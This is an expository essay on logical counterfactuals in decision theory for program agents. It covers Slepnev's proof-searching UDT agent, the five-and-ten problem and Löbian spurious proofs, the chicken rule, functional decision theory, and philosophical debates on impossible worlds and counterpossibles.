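A program can compare its options by supposing only that it returns a certain answer, then using logic to work out what else would be true. It does not have to decide whether it is supposing a change in its scoring or only in its output. Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He wanted to make precise Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Slepnev's agent makes no observations, so its policy is a single action.

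### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Slepnev's setup, the world is a program, `world()`, that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. It calls another program, `agent()`, which returns a number that stands for an action. The agent has the source code of both programs, so it has no uncertainty about the facts. Its task is to make `world()` return as high a number as possible.

Newcomb's problem fits in a few lines. Let 1 mean taking only the second box, and 2 mean taking both:

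```
def world():
    first_box = 1000
    if agent() == 2:
        second_box = 0
    else:
        second_box = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return first_box + second_box
    return second_box
```

The first call to `agent()` is the being's prediction, and the second call is the choice itself.

The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form `agent() == A implies world() == U`, where "implies" is the material conditional. It then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U. Here it quickly proves that `agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000` and that `agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000`. Both proofs need only the text of `world()`, with the same number substituted for both calls to `agent()`. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

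McCarthy and Hayes's method of disconnecting a machine's outputs would change only one of the two calls. Slepnev's agent accounts for both, without anyone having to mark the copies, because it reasons about what `agent()` returns wherever that value appears. If the being ran a program with different code that always gave the same answer as `agent()`, and the agent could prove this, the theorems would cover that program too.

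Since the agent returns 1, "agent() == 2" is false, and every material conditional with it as the premise is true. One of these is "agent() == 2 implies world() == 5000000". If the agent had found a proof of it, five million would have been the largest number on the list, and the agent would have taken both boxes. But then the premise would have been true and world() would have returned 1000, so the agent's proof system would have proved something false about a simple computer program. If the system is sound, meaning it proves only truths, no such proof exists. In general, the agent makes the premise of the winning theorem true by acting on it, so with a sound system it receives the payoff stated in the theorem.

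A proof that made an option look too bad would do no harm either. Suppose the agent could prove that taking one box implies a payoff of 0. Combined with the easy theorem about the million, this would make "agent() == 1" imply a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with a few more steps the agent could prove that taking one box implies a payoff of a billion. It would then take one box, which would refute the theorem that doing so yields 0. The agent has this protection only if it collects every theorem within its limit, rather than stopping at the first one it finds for each action.

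The agent cannot use this same reasoning to conclude that it will return 1, a conclusion that would leave it unable to evaluate the other option. A reader of the post worked out why. To conclude that the two easy theorems are the only ones, the agent would have to prove that its proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

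Slepnev thought he had started with deterministic programs and ended with "a workable concept of 'could'". He limited the claim to what an agent can work out about itself, and expected an agent that reasoned about another agent in the same way to fail badly.

### What the losing theorem means

Another commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asked what the argument shows about the option that the agent rejects. Suppose the search finds that action 1 implies 5 and action 2 implies 1000. The agent takes action 2 and the world returns 1000, which confirms the second theorem but not the first. The commenter held that "if the agent had returned 1, the world would have returned 5" has no clear meaning here beyond the fact that the search found the first theorem.

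The commenter then replaced proofs with probabilities. In the example, the agent consults a function that assigns a probability to any logical statement, and the world returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A malicious function could assign 99 percent to "action 1 implies 1" and 99 percent to "action 2 implies 5". The agent would then take action 2 and get 5. Both statements would be true, the second because it describes what happened and the first because its premise is false, so checking their truth would not expose the function as malicious.

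Slepnev replied that such a function could be completely truthful and still evil, and that the distinction between truth and provability seemed central to decision theory. If the consequences of actions an agent does not take were just the true conditionals about those actions, the malicious function would have discovered some of them. In Newcomb's problem, the agent did well because its proof system could prove the useful conditionals but not the misleading ones.

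### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that searches for proofs can also prove the misleading ones. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice the danger, and Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, worked out a concrete case. The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the universe and the agent roughly like this:

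```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5

def A():
    search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)",
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. If the search goes on long enough, the agent finds a proof of the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, and takes the five dollars. This is surprising because it seems the agent could only prove the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, in which case it would fall back on taking ten.

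The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem holds that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. A system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every P.

Let □P mean that P is provable, and assume that the system proves □P → P. A standard technique for self-reference gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P. If S is provable, then □S → P is provable too. The system can also check the proof of S, so □S is provable, and from these two it can prove P. By our assumption, P is then true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. Since it has now proved S, it can also prove □S, and P follows.

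Now let P be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". The agent ends up with five dollars as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P, or of some other sentence with x > y, and the agent returns 5.
3. Since A() = 5, the universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since A() is not 10, the second half of P is a material conditional with a false premise, so it is true as well.
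5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of the agent and the universe, so the agent's proof system can carry them out. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

P is true, and the agent's reasoning is valid. The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten implies getting nothing, and that conditional is true because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A spurious counterfactual is a conditional that makes an action look bad only because the agent will not take it. More computing time doesn't help, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof at all.

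The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced a primer on Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire. The announcement explained that the institute's researchers cited the theorem so often because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

The problem arises when an agent compares actions. In a December 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considered an agent that acts once it has proved that an action achieves some goal, such as getting at least seven dollars. This agent relies on a single conditional and makes the premise true by acting, as Slepnev's agent does with its winning theorem. It cannot prove that taking the five yields at least seven dollars, because it would then take the five and the proof would be wrong.

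Real agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one available, so an agent with a fixed target might seem more realistic. But real agents would still like to improve on their default action. Fallenstein used the name "meliorizer" for an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that another action is better. To do that, it must also prove something about the fallback, which it won't take if it succeeds. The five-and-ten agent above is a meliorizer whose fallback is taking the ten-dollar bill.

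### Which proof the agent finds first

The code above treats the two bills differently, because a proof can only lead the agent to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is a slight cheat. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both bills are worth and take the better one. Its choice depends on the order it checks proofs in. If it starts with the shortest, it will take the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value.

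An agent that knows its own search order can go wrong in a different way. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied agents that can tell whether any given statement is provable. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. If it is provable that the agent will not take the ten, it is also provable that taking the ten implies a payoff of 0. The agent then keeps the 0 without trying 10, compares it with 5, and takes the five. So if it is provable that the agent will not take the ten, it does not take the ten. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent does not take the ten. An otherwise identical agent that tries 10 first for the ten-dollar bill takes it.

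In Slepnev's 2012 example, one program searches for proofs, and a separate agent checks each proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. The search program ignores the obvious proof that taking the five dollars isn't best and looks only for a proof that it is, which exists by Löb's theorem. The agent checks that proof, finds it valid and takes the five dollars. Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on these agents with Slepnev, commented that a program like this could get an agent to do anything.

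cousin_it was more troubled by the thought that someone could build such a search program by accident. Suppose the universe has to do a long calculation before it pays out the ten dollars. An honest proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten has to follow the calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because all it needs to know about that branch of the program is that the agent will not go there. The spurious proof therefore stays about the same length however complicated the universe becomes, while the honest one grows. A designer who had the search begin with actions that were likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless, could end up with an agent that takes the five.

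If the long calculation gave 0 instead of 10, the same agent would correctly take the five, but without having learned anything about that result.

### The chicken rule

In 2011 Nesov proposed a rule to block these proofs. If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls this playing chicken with the universe. He combined the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Since a program that searches for a proof stops exactly when there is one, the agent can use the oracle to learn whether a statement has a proof of any length. The new agent has three steps:

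1. If the proof system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that the system proves that taking the action implies that payoff. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, a sound system cannot prove that the agent does not take the ten, because step 1 would then make the agent take it and the proved statement would be false. Nor can the system prove that taking the ten implies a payoff of 0. It can already prove that taking the ten implies a payoff of 10, and the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent can therefore find only a payoff of 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, so it takes the ten, and step 1 is never triggered.

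We can work out that the agent takes the ten, but its proof system can't prove this, because our argument assumes that the system is sound. The system therefore can't rule out either action. Slepnev wrote that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

The rule also gives some protection without an oracle. Suppose an agent searches all proofs up to some length and takes any action it proves it will not take. If its proof system is consistent, no such proof exists within that length, because the system could also prove that the agent finds the proof and takes the action. The agent can therefore meet a spurious conditional based on such a proof only if it searches for conditionals beyond that length. Someone still has to choose the length, and Slepnev disliked having a "magic constant" in the code that nothing in the universe program determines. With the oracle, he could give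 a cleaner guarantee that the agent takes the action with the highest payoff whenever the system proves a payoff for every action.

That guarantee does not cover universes where some action has no provable payoff. These are common when two different programs play against each other, because each may be unable to prove what the other will do. Slepnev said he had no good account of such cases.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for the simple agents in his paper, nothing weaker than the chicken rule is certain to work. If all we know in advance is which actions and payoffs are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with the highest possible payoff or with a made-up value above every possible payoff. An agent that searches in this order follows the chicken rule without needing it as a separate rule. If it could prove that it would not take an action,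 it could also prove that the action had the top payoff, and so it would take that action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to calculate what such an agent does without having an oracle. The method translates both programs into provability logic, where the symbol □ means "it is provable that". Take a universe that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 implies a payoff of 10. Reading the code gives two statements:

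- The payoff is 10 exactly when the agent takes action 1.
- The agent takes action 1 exactly when □(the agent takes action 1 → the payoff is 10).

If we use the first statement to replace "the payoff is 10" in the second, the part in brackets becomes "the agent takes action 1 → the agent takes action 1". This is trivially provable, so the agent takes action 1. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that larger cases have solutions too, and a computer can find them.

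Benson-Tilsen did not find the chicken rule fully satisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. He also thought it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

The rule also has a strange effect on how the agent evaluates the actions it rejects. In a variant of the game, the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars unless the proof system proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it is worth nothing. A program that takes the ten without searching for proofs gets ten dollars, but an agent that follows the chicken rule takes the five. Its proof system can prove, by another application of Löb's theorem, that the agent would take the ten only because of the chicken rule, after the system had proved that it would not. In that case the bill is worthless. The agent therefore compares five dollars with what it would get if its own proof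 system had gone wrong, which is a definite alternative but not the one most people have in mind when they ask what the ten-dollar bill is worth.

### A little uncertainty

Real agents seldom prove anything about themselves, and no physical computer is perfectly reliable. An agent might therefore avoid the five-and-ten problem by never being quite certain what it will do.

Ordinary probability theory makes this difficult because it requires an agent to assign probability 1 to every logical truth. If the agent knows its own code, its action is a logical truth, so every other action has probability 0. If it will take the five, the probabilities conditional on taking the ten are 0/0, which is undefined, as in Emmy's case. The material conditional allowed the agent to assign any payoff to the ten, but conditional probability gives the ten no payoff.

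A probabilistic counterpart to the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity above 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

Uncertainty about the situation does not prevent this error either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can be 95 percent sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem and still reason badly about that case. Suppose that in the other 5 percent it correctly expects each bill to be worth its face value. If it has a spurious proof that taking the ten in the five-and-ten problem yields nothing, it expects 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 dollars from taking the ten, and 5 dollars from taking the five. It therefore takes the five, and the conditional "if the agent takes the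 ten, it gets nothing" is true in the five-and-ten problem, as before, because the agent does not take the ten.

A small chance of hardware failure gives every action a positive probability, which removes the 0/0, but the resulting expected values can be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose that the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, that a damaged agent loses 100 through its other mistakes, and that the agent goes right only when a ray hits it. The expected value given that it goes right is then 10 − 100 = −90. This is true whether the chance of a ray is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, because the calculation covers only the cases where the ray has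 hit.

The agent therefore goes left, which ensures that only a cosmic ray will ever send it right. The −90 is a correct conditional expectation, but it describes cases in which a cosmic ray has made the agent malfunction. The agent needs to know what would happen if it simply decided to turn right.

People can make equally strange predictions about themselves without harm. If you know that you will take ten dollars over five, you might think that you would have to be blind to take the five. The prediction may be odd, but you still take the ten, which is the right choice. The formal agent can instead get stuck taking the five and making absurd predictions about the ten.

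A designer could also make the agent slip at random now and then, so that it sometimes takes each action. This works for the two bills. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the agent and the being's copy of it slip together. If they slip independently, the agent's slips are unrelated to the copy's behavior, so taking both boxes always looks worth a thousand dollars more than taking one, as it does in causal decision theory. If they slip together, taking one box looks worth a million. But cousin_it objected that giving all the copies the same random numbers amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out by logic. Agents that act at random to learn, which researchers call forced exploration, run into further trouble when other agents can predict them.

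### Is the material conditional to blame?

The five-and-ten problem can look like a defect of a single technique. The agent needs a counterfactual, but its designers have given it a material conditional because that is what proof systems handle. Stalnaker's example of the opinion survey had already shown that the material conditional is a poor guide to untaken options. If this diagnosis is right, agents built in almost any other way would take the ten dollars.

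The diagnosis is right about the spurious proof, which depends on counting a conditional as true because its premise is false. But the cosmic-ray agent does not use material conditionals, and it still rejects an action because of what would have to be true for it to take that action. Conditional probability also gives no sensible answer for an action with probability 0. Both agents use information about their own behavior to judge the actions they will not take, and replacing the material conditional with another kind of conditional does not by itself prevent that.

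Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested keeping material conditionals but filtering out the spurious ones. One idea was to discard "if P then Q" when its shortest proof works by proving that P is false. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Another idea was to trust only conditionals that the agent can prove without examining its own code, as in Newcomb's problem. But the agent may not know which parts of the universe program are its own code, and it may have to examine itself to recognize a copy written differently.

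A more direct remedy is to replace A with another program and ask what the universe returns, rather than ask what follows from "A() = 10". Benson-Tilsen notes that this would value every option correctly in the universes he studies, where the payoff depends only on the action. He kept the logical version because he wanted to understand agents that use deduction to recognize copies of themselves.

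A later repair takes the same approach. For each action, the agent constructs a modified version of itself that always takes that action in the current situation and otherwise behaves as before. It then looks for proofs about what the universe returns when it contains the modified version. In the five-and-ten problem, one modified agent takes the five and gets 5, and the other takes the ten and gets 10, so the original agent takes the ten. Neither proof assumes that a program returns something it does not, so the agent can no longer make a bad conditional true by refusing an action.

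The repair works only if the universe program has a slot for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant regard dividing the universe into an agent and a hole for it as "most of the work". In Newcomb's problem, if the being's prediction and the choice both depend on whatever program is in the slot, the agent considers replacing both and takes one box. If the being has its own separate copy of the original code, the agent considers replacing only itself and takes both boxes. Whoever writes the universe program decides which case applies before the agent starts to reason. Copies caused the same trouble for McCarthy and Hayes.

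The modified agents can also differ from the original in ways that matter to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that the opponent reads the agent's code and cooperates only with a program whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. It then defects against a modified agent that always cooperates, as well as against one that always defects. The agent therefore concludes that it should defect, although a program that made its cooperation depend on the opponent's could have got the opponent to cooperate. The repair can avoid this result if we also assume that opponents treat a fixed commitment to an action in the same way as a decision to take it, but an opponent that can read code has no obvious reason to treat them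 the same.

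## The search for a correct logical counterfactual, 2014 to 2018

The chicken rule and the other repairs each fix one kind of agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wanted a definition of a good decision that they could use to check any agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which began as a 2014 technical report, describes such a definition as a procedure that takes a description of an environment and of one agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. The procedure would not have to be runnable, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that people who could not say what the best decision is in theory were probably not ready to build programs that look for it in practice.

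The obvious way to choose an action is to list the available ones, work out how much utility each would bring, and pick the highest. A deterministic program will take only one of them, but a definition of the best action still has to give the others a value. Otherwise, whatever the program does would count as best because there would be nothing to compare it with.

### Why the agent might not fix the problem itself

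Soares and Fallenstein argue that an intelligent agent that evaluates actions badly and can rewrite its own code would correct only some of its mistakes. Suppose an agent that follows CDT is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can see that making itself a cooperator will cause the copy to be one too, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and remains a defector.

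The agent wants the same thing at both times but evaluates its options with different counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. An agent that improves itself gets better at hitting the target it already has, which may be a bad one.

In the retro blackmail example, a researcher has obtained the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays the researcher 100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. It would benefit from making itself refuse to pay, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and not release the virus. But the agent's present choice has no causal effect on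 what the researcher predicts from the old code. An agent that follows CDT therefore leaves itself willing to pay, and might spend money to avoid the rewrite.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein tried to define the missing counterfactuals, first with graphs and then with proofs. "Counterpossible" is the philosophers' term for a logical counterfactual.

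The graph-based version extends Pearl's causal models with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, A(), and arrows from that node to every event that depends on the output. To evaluate an action, we set the node to that action, update everything downstream and calculate the expected utility.

The new graph handles the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A causal graph has separate nodes for the two players' moves, so an agent that uses it defects for the same reason that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its copy does the same, and the agent gets a payoff of 1. In the new graph, A() determines both moves. Setting it to "cooperate" gives the agent 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

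The method is hard to apply to an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In the right graph, the opponent's move depends on both A() and a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A person who has been told the setup can draw that graph, but Soares and Fallenstein had no procedure for deriving it from a description of the world. A search for copies of the agent would miss this opponent because it is not a copy. Even an exact copy might be hard to recognize if it were written in another programming language. If an opponent has only a rough model of the agent, it is unclear how much changing A() should change what the opponent does.

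### A search through proofs

The environment is itself an algorithm, and it contains the agent. If we could work out what "A() = a" implies for every other algorithm, we could apply this directly to the environment and would not need a graph. The proof-based version is a relative of Slepnev's agent:

```
def best_action(E, A):
    for outcome in outcomes:          # from best to worst
        for action in actions:
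            if arithmetic proves "A() = action implies E() = outcome":
                return action
    return the first action on the list
```

Here `E` is the environment, and "arithmetic" is Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. The procedure needs a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they are defining the best action rather than writing a practical program.

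In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the procedure first looks for an action that provably yields 3 and finds none. It then looks for one that yields 2, finds that cooperating does, and returns "cooperate". It also solves retro blackmail. If the agent refuses to pay, the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus, so the procedure can prove that refusing costs nothing.

The procedure fails on a much simpler agent, a program that always returns "Low". Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, so High is the best action. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure evaluates Med before High, it selects Med as the best action.

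This error does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself, because Benson-Tilsen had shown that an agent that searches from the best outcome downward automatically obeys the chicken rule. But a definition of good decisions is supposed to also cover other agents, and the error can arise whenever arithmetic proves that an agent does not take some action. Soares and Fallenstein wondered how complex something must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" on it would qualify.

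Finding only sound proofs does not guarantee a satisfying result either. In a game of Slepnev's, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number they wrote if the total is at most 10, and nothing otherwise. A person who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting it to write 1. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, its best reply. Soares and Fallenstein found it uncomfortable that being better at prediction could leave an agent worse off.

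They also asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate if it returned a different output, and how this would affect other algorithms. They wrote that "it is not clear that these questions are meaningful", but remained optimistic about further research. Some questions about logical counterfactuals do seem to have sensible answers. P equals NP if, roughly, computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If that were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This conclusion would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP are different. Yet in classical logic a provably false statement implies every statement, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer this conclusion to its opposite.

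### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed the graph-based approach into a general theory of choice. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run.

Functional decision theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because their outputs depend on the same function, even if neither has any causal effect on the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the color of the other. When an agent imagines acting differently, it should change everything that depends on its decision function and leave such coincidences alone.

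The agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observations x. Its choice is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is utility, E is expected value, and "do" is Pearl's intervention. The formula for CDT is almost the same, except that the agent intervenes on its physical act. In FDT, the agent intervenes on a variable that stands for the output of its own calculation. The agent can include this variable in its model before it knows the value.

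In Newcomb's problem, this gives the two options the same values as EDT does, so the agent takes one box. The two theories disagree in the following case. An agent has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost a million dollars. A perfect and honest predictor writes to ask for a thousand dollars, but only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying would show that the house has no termites, so an agent that follows EDT pays. In the FDT agent's graph, the decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Paying would only lose the agent a thousand dollars, so it refuses.

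Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more direct formula, in which the agent supposes that a logical sentence is true and updates its beliefs accordingly. They say they do not know how to define that operation, so their formula requires the graph as an input, and in their examples they drew the graphs themselves. Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares were unsure whether Pearl's framework could be extended to do so. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

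They nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and account for it. These examples support the claim that someone can reason about an impossibility if they don't know it is impossible. They are weaker evidence that an agent can do so once it has worked out its own output.

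The theory has elements of both the view that agents discover counterfactuals and the view that they construct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent's imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, and say that these need not be possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. But they also require a graph that accurately describes how changing a logical variable affects everything else. Something must therefore make the graph's arrows correct, and the paper does not explain what it is.

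### Impossible worlds

Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts make every conditional with an impossible if-clause true, and philosophers had been arguing about that result for decades. The standard counterexample, due to Daniel Nolan, concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible. Consider two claims:

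- If Hobbes had done this in secret, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared.
- If Hobbes had done this in secret, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared.

Only the second seems true. To get this result, many philosophers add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. "If A, then B" is then true when B holds in the closest worlds where A does, whether or not those worlds are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists other uses for impossible worlds, such as describing inconsistent stories and the beliefs of people who have not noticed they contradict themselves.

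Berto, French and colleagues (2017) give a simple version of the impossible-worlds account in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. At possible worlds, the usual rules of logic determine which complex sentences are true. At impossible worlds, each sentence receives its truth value directly, so "A and B" can be true where A is false. For every sentence A, a relation links each world to the worlds where A holds and other things are equal. A conditional with an impossible if-clause is false if its then-clause is false at one of the linked worlds.

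We can apply this to the delivery cart, whose program returns "north" every time. Suppose we link the actual world to one impossible world, where the program returns "south" and the payoff is 3. Then "if the program returned 'south', the payoff would be 3" is true, and the same sentence with 30 is false. But we could have chosen an impossible world where the payoff is 30 instead. Both choices satisfy the formal conditions. The semantics shows how such conditionals can differ in truth value, but the agent needs to know which impossible world is closest.

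Few philosophers have tried to say in detail what makes one impossible world closer than another. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed counting the sentences in each world that contradict the relevant background facts. The world with fewer is closer, and if they tie, the closer world is the one that preserves more of the implications relevant to the speaker. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, doubts that counting will give a useful measure when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* proves that Brogaard and Salerno's account has a counterintuitive consequence. Even if the counting worked, the background facts and relevant implications would come from the speaker's context. An agent using this measure would have to supply them itself, and they would largely determine the payoffs it assigned to its actions.

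### Williamson's defense of triviality

Williamson thinks that all these conditionals are true. He argues that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. Something impossible could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. He compares this with "every unicorn is a fish", which sounds wrong but is true on the usual logical reading because there are no unicorns to be counterexamples.

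Williamson also appeals to proofs by contradiction. Let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, since it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime. Williamson argues that opponents who count a conditional as false when it leads from a subtle impossibility to an obvious one will have to reject good proofs.

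Williamson explains the Hobbes example as a mistake. People usually judge a conditional by supposing the if-clause and asking whether they would then accept the then-clause. They imagine Hobbes at work in his room, see no reason for distant children to care, and reject the conditional without using the fact that his task was impossible. He regards this procedure as a useful rule of thumb that fails for impossible suppositions. *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) points out that the false judgments such a rule produces feel as intuitive as the true ones.

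Berto and colleagues reply by rejecting a principle of Williamson's logic, that whatever follows logically from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it. In classical logic every contradiction implies every other, so this principle would make it true that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. They think that sentence is plainly wrong. They keep the principle for possible suppositions, so the logic of ordinary counterfactuals doesn't change. The last step of a proof by contradiction also remains valid for them, since "if A, then B" and "not B" still imply "not A". The dispute is over whether they can make the earlier steps true, such as those about p! + 1.

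If Williamson is right, an agent that knows its own output cannot rank its other actions by asking which logical counterfactuals are true, because they all are. It could still use the rule of thumb by supposing that it takes the ten-dollar bill and accepting "I get ten dollars" but not "I get nothing". This would give a useful ranking, but the agent would be rejecting a true conditional, so something other than truth would have to make its judgments good.

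### Schwarz's contingent alternative

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood at all, when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is contingent (it could be true or false) because some possible agents do choose A in the same situation. An agent that is certain to take the five-dollar bill could then consider agents that take the ten, without supposing that any program returns something it does not.

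Schwarz also thinks that nobody has a good model of how to suppose an impossible proposition. If the agent reasons as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, every proposition follows, including that the second box contains a round square. If it remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, its probabilities violate the laws of probability. The agent also has to decide what else to keep fixed. If FDT returns B for one problem and the agent supposes that it returns A, the theory doesn't specify whether FDT's answers to other problems should stay the same.

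The two kinds of supposition can lead to different choices. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might never have existed, so FDT tells him to have them. If he instead supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice need not change, so he can avoid the misery by not having children.

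Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar alternative, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They replied that the being in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the being predicting as if the actual function behaved differently, which is again impossible. This reply is strong if the being already has a separate copy of the code, but weaker if the being examined the agent before filling the boxes, since it would then have examined a different agent and predicted that agent's choice. Supposing different source code, as Jessica Taylor later proposed, removes the logical impossibility but does not settle what else in the world should change with the code.

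### What a success would have had to deliver

The correct counterfactuals seem easy to identify from outside a problem, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the person who poses the problem has already defined it as a function of the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, we write the universe first and then put an agent in it. If that agent takes the five, we can try a different agent. The agent itself cannot observe this function, because it sees only the action it takes and what follows.

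A successful account would therefore have had to start from a description of the world that did not specify which parts were the agent or its copies. It would have had to assign a definite value to every action, including those the agent provably does not take. These values would have had to reflect the opponent that matches the agent's move 80 percent of the time, but not a coincidental link between the agent's choice and the termites. The account would also have had to identify the best action for the program that always returns "Low", or explain why that program has no options.

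Getting the expected answers in these examples would not have shown that a method was correct, since researchers had decided what the answers should be before they had a method. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed an independent test based on how much utility agents get in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. But they had no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz objected that defenders of CDT would not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

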